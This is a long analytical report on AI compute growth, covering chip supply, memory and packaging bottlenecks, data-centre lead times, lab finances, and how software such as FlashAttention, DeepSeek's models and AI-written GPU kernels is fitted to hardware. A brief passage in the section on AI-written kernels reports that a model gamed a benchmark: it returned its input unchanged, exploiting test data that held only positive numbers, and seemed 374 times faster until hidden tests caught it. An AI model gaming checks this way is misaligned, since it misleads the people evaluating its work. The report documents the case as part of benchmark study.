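| OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of AI computing | 15–20% | 1.3–1.6× a year | About 2029–2031 |

### Chips

An AI chip has three main components. TSMC uses machines from the Dutch company ASML to make the logic silicon, which does the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then mounts both on the third component, a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process it calls CoWoS. A shortage of any one component limits the number of finished chips.

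Packaging ran short first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the output of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, in late 2024 and early 2025. Supply then eased but was short again in September 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to raise CoWoS capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028.

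If capacity takes two years to double, it will grow 1.4× a year. Speed per chip has grown 1.4× to 1.6× a year, so computing could grow about 2.0× to 2.3× a year, not 2.5×. Even this is optimistic, because some chips became faster by becoming larger, and larger chips take up more of each wafer. But designers can also buy packaging from other companies, such as Amkor and Intel.

Memory became the main bottleneck in 2025. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, twice as much as the H200, and the four designers bought nearly all the high-bandwidth memory made in the second half of the year. Epoch AI's figures imply that the designers' spending on it rose from roughly $11 billion in 2024 to $31 billion in 2025. All three suppliers of it are effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

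Memory makers can switch production from other products to AI, but only until AI uses all of their capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use most of the world's memory-manufacturing capacity in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Diverting the remaining 31% in 2027 would increase AI's supply by only 45%. The memory shortage has already raised the prices of laptops and phones.

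Rents for AI chips show that demand has grown faster than supply. The cost of renting an H100, a four-year-old chip, had been falling as expected, but in 2026 it began to rise steeply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the increase in GPU rents at about 30% by May.

The supply of logic silicon has more room to grow. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. Beyond that, growth depends on ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. ASML can make about 65 of its standard model in 2026, plans to make 30% more in 2027, and is looking into another 30% increase for 2028 (ASML, 2026).

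In October ASML said that this would not meet demand in either year (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Some customers already want machines for 2029 and 2030. These are forecasts rather than orders, and customers could still cut them.

A rough calculation suggests that AI would need more than half of all leading-edge logic wafers by around 2030 to keep its computing growing 2.5× a year. This assumes that leading-edge capacity grows 1.3× a year and that each wafer yields 1.4× as much computing as the year before. AI's share of the wafers, which was 11% in 2025, would then have to grow by 2.5 ÷ (1.3 × 1.4), or about 1.37× a year. Once AI used nearly all the wafers, its computing could grow only about 1.8× a year.

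### Buildings and electricity

AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, if computing grows 2.5× a year, its power use grows about 1.8× a year, or tenfold in four years.

Large sites also take longer to build. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long a laboratory has to wait for new computing at different levels of investment.

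| Investment | What it requires | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgraded chip factories | 2 years |
| $300 billion | New chip factories | 4–5 years |

Large data centres vary a lot in how long they take to build. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The developer Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts at its site in Abilene, Texas, two years after starting construction. Meta's Hyperion, with more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years.

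On average, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. Epoch AI argues that this will slow investment, because investors prefer to see the returns from one expansion before paying for the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that until about 2035.

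So far, spending on computing has sped up. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Laboratories have also been signing contracts years ahead without waiting for returns. But these contracts don't make data centres or chip factories any quicker to build, so construction times could still limit how fast the supply of computing grows.

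### How long should a training run last?

About a third of past growth in training compute came from longer training runs. Lengthening them eventually stops being worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods.

Epoch AI assumes that chips' price-performance improves 1.35× a year and methods improve 3× a year. Together, these make each dollar of training 4.05 times as effective after a year, or about 12% more effective after a month. Suppose a developer has fixed a release date and must choose when to start training. Starting a four-month run a month earlier adds 25% more training, which is more than the 12% gained by waiting. Starting a twelve-month run a month earlier adds only 8%, so it is better to wait.

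For a run of L years, the result is proportional to

L × e<sup>−gL</sup>, where g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40

The first factor is the amount of training, and the second is what the developer loses by using older chips and methods. Their product is largest when L = 1/g, or 0.715 years, which matches Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months.

| Length of run | Result compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 79% |
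| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown 1.4× a year since 2020 and will reach their limit in about May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). Growth in training compute would then slow to about 2.4× a year unless developers added chips faster.

The limit may already be closer than that. If methods improve 6× a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the best length for a training run falls to 5.7 months. The largest runs are usually estimated to last about three and a half months, so extending one to the best length would gain a developer only about 11%.

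Developers can partly avoid the limit by adding new chips during a run. They can also use more chips from the start, but that costs more money and uses more of the scarce supply.

### Can laboratories keep paying?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, almost 60% of its revenue. If that spending kept growing 4× a year, it would reach an annual rate of about $640 billion by late 2028, close to what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on capital projects in 2026.

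Revenue has kept up with the cost of computing so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion in one quarter. That 47% increase was much smaller than the previous quarter's 144%, but if it continued, revenue would still grow 4.7× in a year. If growth slowed to 20% a quarter, revenue would only double in a year, and a computing bill growing 4× a year would soon exceed it.

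Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. To replace it, Anthropic is making commitments far in advance. Its total spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, have reached $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

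Investors have become more cautious. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres after the midterm elections. Share prices fell again on 4 December.

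Lower share prices could make further growth harder to finance, though they don't cancel orders. According to Epoch AI, capital spending already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits, so they have limited room to fund expansion from earnings.

### Local votes and deliberate delays

On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mainly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

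Companies can build in other towns, so these votes are more likely to add delay and cost than to stop growth across the country. A state or national ban would matter much more. Second Thoughts lists such a ban and a conflict that disrupts chip production in Taiwan among the events that could upset its forecast.

Laboratories can also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues.

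The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic keeps the same number of chips during the pause and can use them for other work. Pauses would affect the supply of computing only if they were long or common enough for laboratories to order fewer chips.

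### Outgrowing the rest of the market

The largest laboratories' computing can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a while, because others use most of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025, or the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Even with xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total was probably less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and social media recommendation systems.

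These estimates are rough because Epoch AI knew the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres but relied on an internal OpenAI memo for Anthropic's. It also had to guess how many of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were already running.

OpenAI's computing has grown about 4× a year, while the world's total grew about 3× in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's total and grow 4× a year while the total grows 3×, their share grows about 1.3× a year. If the total grows only 2.5× a year, in line with recent chip sales, their share grows 1.6× a year.

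| Years from the start | Share if the world grows 3× a year | Share if the world grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | |

The two companies would therefore run out of room to grow in three to five years. It could happen sooner, since Google, Meta and others also want more computing, and much of the existing supply is already committed under long contracts. Renting computing from a competitor is possible but expensive. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

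After that, the laboratories' computing could grow only as fast as the world's total. To keep that total growing 4× a year while chips become 1.3 times as cost-effective each year, companies would have to triple their spending every year. Total spending on AI data centres and chips may be about $1 trillion in 2027, so tripling it every year would bring it to more than $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

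A laboratory can also make its training runs larger without adding chips. Final training runs take perhaps a tenth of its research computing, and experiments take most of the rest. Moving everything into a single run would make that run ten times larger, which equals 1.4 years of growth at 5× a year, but would leave no computing for testing new methods.

### Can scaling continue to 2030?

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the supply of chips would allow a training run of 9×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030, with a range from 10<sup>29</sup> to 5×10<sup>30</sup>. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, is 9.4×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the largest run grew 5× a year for four more years, it would reach about 6×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, below the 2030 estimate of 9×10<sup>29</sup>. At 2.4× a year, the growth rate if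 runs don't get longer, it would reach 3×10<sup>28</sup>.

This forecast is compatible with Epoch AI's later argument about construction times, because it covers how many chips the industry could make, not whether investors will pay for them soon enough. The industry could make enough chips for a run of 6×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP even if no company is willing to pay for one.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow towards the end of the decade. It calculates that the computing power of a frontier training system will have risen about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year, from GPT-4's 24,000 A100 chips in 2022 to the 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips planned for Abilene in 2026. Another four years at that rate would require a system 160 times as powerful as Abilene's by 2030, which would need far more than a single gigawatt site even with more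 efficient chips.

If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, such a system would draw about 42 times as much power as Abilene, or 50 gigawatts. That is more than all the AI data centres in the world may have used in late 2025. Developers could spread a training run over many sites, but they would still need the electricity. Continued growth at the past rate therefore looks much more plausible until 2028 than until 2030.

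### What a slowdown would do to AI agents

By METR's measure, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete half the time (their 50% time horizon) doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculated how this trend would change if computing grew more slowly in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025).

They assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of methods A:

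Y = F(AC)

They also assume that methods improve through experiments, which use an amount of computing E:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. This rate can stay constant only if A<sup>β</sup> grows as fast as E<sup>λ</sup>. In the long run, therefore,

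growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Suppose a 1% increase in AC lengthens the time horizon by ε%. If training and experiments both take a fixed share of research computing, they grow at the same rate, and

growth of Y = ε(1 + λ/β) × growth of research computing

The growth rates here are logarithmic. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research computing grew at steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of computing also halves that of the time horizon, and each doubling of the time horizon takes 14 months instead of seven.

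Whitfill and colleagues tested this with models of different sizes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single value of ε explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and test, or 95% after adjusting for how well each model's training divided computing between model size and amount of text. But most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models.

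One forecast bases future computing on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14 in 2028, a milestone four doublings beyond that point arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings beyond it arrives 56 months late. The delays grow if returns also diminish, as there were hints of in the largest models. In that case, the ability to complete one-week tasks with 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

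The most important assumption is that computing, not research labour, limits progress in methods. Another version of the analysis included human researchers, whose number at OpenAI has grown about 1.6× a year. In that version, halving the growth of computing slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so including human labour made little difference.

AI labour could offset much of a slowdown in the growth of computing. Suppose research computing has grown 3.3× a year and AI agents make research labour grow 4× a year instead of 1.6×. Under the same formula, halving the growth of computing would leave progress only about 11% slower than it was with human researchers and fast-growing computing. But this formula lets labour replace computing quite easily. If agents can't test their ideas without more chips, AI labour would offset less of the slowdown.

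The evidence since then counts against the strict assumption but doesn't refute it. METR thinks AI labour probably caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, while Tadepalli puts AI labour's share below half. Anthropic's quarterly computing bill rose from about $3 billion to nearly $10 billion between the first and third quarters of 2026. Some of the increase went to serving customers and to higher prices, but Whitfill and colleagues' model would predict faster progress from whatever went to research.

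Separating the two explanations would require a period when AI labour kept growing but the supply of computing grew more slowly. No leading American laboratory has had such a period yet.

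## Do new chips change how software is written?

If the supply of chips grows more slowly, developers have more reason to get extra work out of the chips they have. AI developers do this by fitting software to the hardware at every level, from the order in which a program reads memory to the design of whole models. A chip's performance also depends on its software, and without good software it can run many times slower than its peak speed.

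### Two versions of the claim

In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued that silicon transistors cannot get much smaller, so further performance gains must come from software, algorithms and hardware design. They expected these gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", unlike the steady gains from shrinking transistors.

In a lecture, Schardl (2023) showed how much software alone can do by multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices with code fitted increasingly well to the hardware.

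| Version | Seconds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| C | 1,156 | 18× |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× |
| Compiler optimisation | 55 | 3.3× |
| Parallel loops | 3.0 | 18× |
| Work split into blocks | 1.3 | 2.3× |
| Instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.39 | 3.3× |

The total gain is 53,000-fold. Reordering the loops lets the processor read numbers that are next to each other in memory, which arrive together, though the amount of arithmetic stays the same. The last three steps fit the code to a processor with many cores and wide instructions, and together contribute a factor of 140. AI developers can't expect gains this large, because PyTorch, the framework most of them use, already passes matrix multiplications to well-tuned code.

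In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued, more controversially, that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Specialised chips would make this worse, she argued. A new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so designers preferred methods that already had a large market.

### Hooker's cases and how to test them

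Her earliest example is Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not make the parts precisely enough. Others rediscovered his main ideas a century later.

Neural networks are her most important case. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to large matrix multiplications. The popular programming languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, suited the rival approach of writing knowledge down as logical rules. Deep networks became successful only after researchers began using GPUs, which were designed for computer graphics. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

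Hooker pointed to capsule networks as a recent idea that may have been held back by existing chips. This image-recognition design runs reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text-diffusion models may be at a similar disadvantage because chip designers have optimised for transformers.

Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Even the success of neural networks has another explanation, since large data sets became available at about the same time as suitable GPUs.

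Three kinds of evidence would count against her argument. One is a winning method that also needs less arithmetic than its rival, since its success could then be explained without considering how well it suits the chips. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, transformers needed far fewer operations than LSTMs to reach the same loss. But researchers have spent years refining transformers, and they might have refined LSTMs more if LSTMs had run better on GPUs.

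Another would be a neglected method that still performed worse than its rivals after someone built good hardware for it. Nobody has run that test for capsule networks at a large scale.

The third would be a method that succeeded despite fitting the chips badly. Mixture-of-experts models come close, because they send a lot of data between chips. Developers adopted them anyway, wrote software to handle the traffic, and now run them on racks with much faster links. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes the general point that researchers can also influence hardware design. Still, mixture-of-experts models are not a full example, because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which the chips do best.

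### The same mathematics in a different order

FlashAttention, which Dao, Fu and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an example of software written to suit a chip's memory. It speeds up attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token use information from other tokens.

For each token, the model calculates a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares one token's query with every key to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. With 8,192 tokens, the full table of scores has 67 million entries and fills 134 megabytes at 16 bits per entry. Standard software writes this table to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to calculate the weights, writes the weights to memory, and reads them back to average the values.

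FlashAttention never stores the whole table:

1. It loads a block of queries into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units.
2. It loads a block of keys and values and calculates only the scores for that block.
3. It adds the results to running totals and discards the scores.
4. After going through all the keys, it writes the finished output to main memory.

The difficulty is that each weight depends on all the scores. A score *s* gets the weight e<sup>s</sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>s</sup> over all the keys. FlashAttention therefore keeps two totals, one of e<sup>s</sup> and one of e<sup>s</sup> times the value, and divides the second by the first at the end.

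Suppose the first block has scores of 0 and 1, with values of 10 and 20. Each score s gives its value a weight of e<sup>s</sup>, so the weights total 1 + 2.72 = 3.72 and the weighted values total 10 + 54.4 = 64.4. The second block has scores of 2 and 0, with values of 30 and 40, and adds 8.39 to the first total and 261.7 to the second. Dividing the combined weighted values, 326.0, by the combined weights, 12.11, gives 26.9, the same answer as processing all four scores together. Real scores can make e<sup>s</sup> too large for the number format, so the software subtracts the highest score so far and rescales the totals whenever it finds a higher one.

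During training, the backward pass needs the scores again, and FlashAttention recalculates them. In the team's test on an A100 GPU, this raised the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The gain for a whole model is smaller because attention is only part of the work. BERT trained 15% faster than the industry's record at the time, and GPT-2 trained up to about three times as fast as with a popular implementation.

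This result supports Leiserson and colleagues, since the gain needed no new chip. It also gives Hooker some support. Other researchers had proposed approximate versions of attention that need far fewer operations, but many ran no faster on real GPUs.

Programmers then had to rewrite the code for new chips. The second version of FlashAttention used only about 35% of the H100's peak speed, and a third version, written for that chip, reached 75%. A fourth version now exists for Blackwell. *AVO* (2026), an experiment with an AI agent that writes attention code, used that version as one of its baselines.

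### Models designed around memory and links

DeepSeek designed DeepSeek-V3 (2024) to suit the 2,048 H800 chips it was trained on. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. It was as fast as the H100 at the relevant arithmetic, but its links to other chips in the same server carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. It sends each token to eight of 256 specialised sub-networks, which DeepSeek spread over several servers. The network between servers was slower than the links inside them, so the company limited each token to four servers. The software sends a token to each server only once, and the links inside the server pass it on to the right chips, so reaching all eight sub-networks takes at most four trips over the slower network.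 DeepSeek also set aside 20 of the 132 processor groups on each chip to manage communication.

Eight-bit training needed similar workarounds. The chip's matrix units added up eight-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision, so DeepSeek moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 multiplications. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in comparable 16-bit runs. In a 2025 paper, DeepSeek's engineers asked chip makers for more precise addition and separate circuits for communication.

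The weaker links explain details such as the four-server limit, but not the choice of a mixture of experts, because developers with unrestricted chips chose it too.

By 2026 the cost of memory had become an even stronger influence, because agents need large KV caches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose cache is about 2% of the size of a common design's at one million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a further reduction, to 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that covers the whole text, which is 437 times smaller than in the company's first model. For a million tokens, this part of the cache would need 389 gigabytes in the first model's design, more than the 288 gigabytes on an Nvidia B300, but needs only 0.89 gigabytes in the new one.

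Much of the saving comes from letting several layers share one cache and storing its entries in four bits. DeepSeek also chose to recalculate some data that it could have stored. To resume a conversation, the software needs each layer's detailed record of the most recent tokens. To rebuild this record exactly, a 40-layer model would have to reprocess 40 times as many tokens as the record covers. The software instead reprocesses only the tokens in the record, which introduces a slight error. Like FlashAttention, this method does more arithmetic to reduce memory traffic.

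The model also uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing, which reduces the computation needed for agents' long inputs. Other developers are also reducing memory use. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, for instance, replaces ordinary attention in some layers with a method whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text.

These designs are better evidence than Hooker's historical cases that chips shape AI research, because the designers explain their reasons. DeepSeek names memory capacity, storage and data transfer as the main obstacles to cheaper models, and says it designed V4.1-Flash to address them.

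### The cost of leaving CUDA

A GPU runs small programs called kernels that each perform an operation, such as multiplying two matrices. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. Nvidia also supplies libraries of tuned kernels, including cuBLAS for matrix multiplication. PyTorch calls these automatically, so a researcher can write a model in a few lines of Python without knowing how the chip works.

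Another company's chip can't reach its full theoretical speed until somebody provides equally good versions of all these kernels and of the software that manages them.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) measured the effect by replaying 393 recorded sessions of AI coding agents on Nvidia and AMD chips. The typical request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The table compares AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

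| Model | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | SGLang on both | Nvidia over 20× better at 90 tokens a second per user |
| GLM 5.3 | SGLang on both | Nvidia up to 5× more cost-efficient at 150 tokens a second per user |
| GLM 5.3 | AMD's own ATOM | AMD better value than Nvidia's GB300 rack at some speeds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SGLang on AMD, vLLM on Nvidia | Equal value until 21 August, then Nvidia's B200 ahead |

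(SGLang and vLLM are open-source programs for running models.)

The same AMD chip matched Nvidia's on one model but was 20 times worse on another, so most of the larger gap must come from software. The 20× figure overstates the typical difference, as comparisons near a chip's maximum speed per user tend to do.

Some of the causes were mundane. Until a recent update, AMD's software had no function for batching copies between GPU and CPU memory, so vLLM had to copy a stored KV cache piece by piece. Some tools worked only with CUDA, and AMD users had to build others from source code, while Nvidia users could install them ready-made. AMD had designed ATOM for single questions rather than long conversations, and in one test it at first reused only 5.6% of the earlier text. A software change raised this to 96%.

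ATOM often makes AMD's chips competitive, but Quilici and colleagues report that most AI laboratories don't want to use it because it lacks many features they need. A buyer may therefore have to choose between slower standard software and ATOM, which few others use.

Nvidia's older chips can have the same problem. Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, ran poorly on the H100 and related chips, partly because nobody had written kernels tuned for that model on those chips.

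### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

Chinese companies have a stronger reason to leave CUDA, since they can't buy enough Nvidia chips. In September 2026 DeepSeek released versions of six of its software tools that run on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), DeepSeek gets computing power it lacks from Huawei, and Huawei gets a leading AI laboratory to prove its chips' worth. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

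DeepSeek has already moved some of its customers' traffic to Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of operation with V4.1-Flash. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens, half received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

The quick start depends heavily on the cache. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the input was already cached. Each chip handled 930,000 input tokens a second including cached text, but only 26,000 excluding it.

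The move shows that a large commercial service can run without CUDA. Moving may still take a lot of work for other companies, because DeepSeek writes its own kernels and designed both the model and the software. The figures cover only inference with a single model and include no comparison with Nvidia's chips.

### Can AI write the kernels?

If AI systems could write fast kernels for any chip, moving away from CUDA would become much easier. The standard test, *KernelBench* (2025), gives a model 250 PyTorch programs, ranging from single operations to complete networks, to replace with faster versions. In early 2025, models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the problems on average.

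*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that later, much higher scores were inflated. It gave seven models five attempts at each problem. Kernels from GPT-5.5, the best model, were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the usual rules, but only 0.88 times as fast under stricter rules.

Most of the drop came from a fairer comparison that let PyTorch use the GPU's matrix units. The rest came from hidden tests that caught models cheating. One task was to replace negative numbers with zero, but the usual test data contained only positive numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the data unchanged and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

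The models wrote working code. GPT-5.5 solved at least 96% of the problems at every level, and its code was faster than PyTorch on 52% of the single operations and 32% of the complete networks. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that 46.6% of correct kernels were slower than PyTorch.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, asked how much such kernels would speed up a real model. On 56 single operations, GPT-5.6 wrote correct code for 91% and a verified improvement for 22, with a median speed-up of 1.235×. The saving in total running time is

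saving = share of running time × (1 − 1/speed-up)

added up over all the operations that improve. In transformers, 64–86% of the time went on matrix multiplication and attention, which already have excellent kernels on Nvidia's chips. Only 9–17% went on operations that the team thought AI could improve. Speeding up the whole 17% by 1.235× would save just 3% of the total time, and the team's realistic estimates were 1.3–2.5%. Recommendation systems offered more, with an estimated saving of 8.6%.

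The potential gain should be larger on chips that lack Nvidia's tuned kernels. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 110 PyTorch operations on six chip platforms, using Triton, a programming language that works on all of them. The coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, solved 92% of the operations on Nvidia's platform and 83–96% on the others. Its kernels ran at 0.80 to 0.89 times the speed of the existing code on five platforms, but at only 0.18 times on the sixth. Another agent, AutoKernel, got 87% correct on Nvidia's platform but only 25% on the platform made by the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX.

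Claude Code also took 1.7 to 2 times as long on the other platforms, partly because of compiler errors and missing functions. Using it was still cheap compared with hiring experts. The whole study, which tested many agents and models, cost about $20,000 in fees.

Claude Code's limits were clearer on harder operations. On Nvidia's chips, it solved 94% of the cuBLAS operations, but its kernels ran at half the speed of cuBLAS's. It solved 68% of the specialised operations from vLLM, which include attention and mixture-of-experts kernels. A company moving a language model to another chip would need fast versions of these operations.

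AI therefore already makes it less work to get a model running on an unfamiliar chip, but there is less evidence that it can make the model run fast. These tests may understate what AI can do now, since OpenAI has released stronger models than GPT-5.6. They also leave out many of the problems that held AMD back, such as cache management and missing functions. AI tools may help with those too, but Nvidia's engineers can use the same tools, so easier programming won't necessarily close the gap between AMD and Nvidia.

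### Which parts of the claim hold up

The case for fitting software to hardware is strong. FlashAttention made attention several times faster on an existing chip, and DeepSeek designed its models around limited memory and slow links. Software also affects which chips are worth buying, as the results for AMD show, though a determined company can bear the cost of switching.

Hooker's claim that chips have kept better ideas from being adopted remains unproven. Testing it would require writing kernels for a neglected method, tuned as well as those for transformers, and then comparing the two at the same scale. Until recently, few researchers could do that much programming. AI-written kernels could make such tests practical, even if the kernels are slightly slower than the best human-written ones.

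## Do new chips change how companies operate?

New chips have changed the companies that supply computing far more than the companies that use it. The largest suppliers now design their own chips, sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars and argue about how fast their hardware loses value. AI has spread quickly among users, but most companies see little effect on profit. Even in programming, where AI has made people much more productive, most of the gain is lost before it reaches customers.

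### When a custom chip pays

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) works out when a buyer should switch from general-purpose chips to a specialised design. The specialised chip is faster, but fewer buyers share the cost of designing it. General-purpose chips also keep improving, so a buyer who replaces them regularly may eventually match the specialised chip's speed.

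Their model compares two ways of spending the same money. T is the number of years a specialised chip must stay in use to cost no more than a series of general chips. It pays if its speed-up over today's general chip is at least as large as the average gain from upgrading general chips over those years:

speed-up ≥ (e<sup>rT</sup> − 1) / rT, where r = ln(1 + yearly improvement of general chips)

T = (m/2) × (1 + F/κN)

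Here m is the number of years a buyer keeps a general chip, F is the cost of designing the specialised one, κ is the cost of making one chip of either kind, and N is the number of specialised chips made. The model assumes that a general chip's share of fixed costs makes up half of its cost.

Thompson and Spanuth put F at $30 million, κ at $50 and m at four years. If a company needs 100,000 specialised chips, each ten times as fast as a general one, it pays $350 per chip, of which $300 is for design and $50 for manufacturing. A general chip costs $100, so T is 3.5 × 4 = 14 years. Between 2000 and 2004, general chips' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year. At that rate, the average over 14 years is 44 times the starting level, so a tenfold speed-up isn't enough. From 2008 to 2013 the rate was only 8%, which gives an average of 1.8 times the starting level and makes the specialised chip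 much the better choice.

| Speed-up | Chips needed if general chips improve 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |

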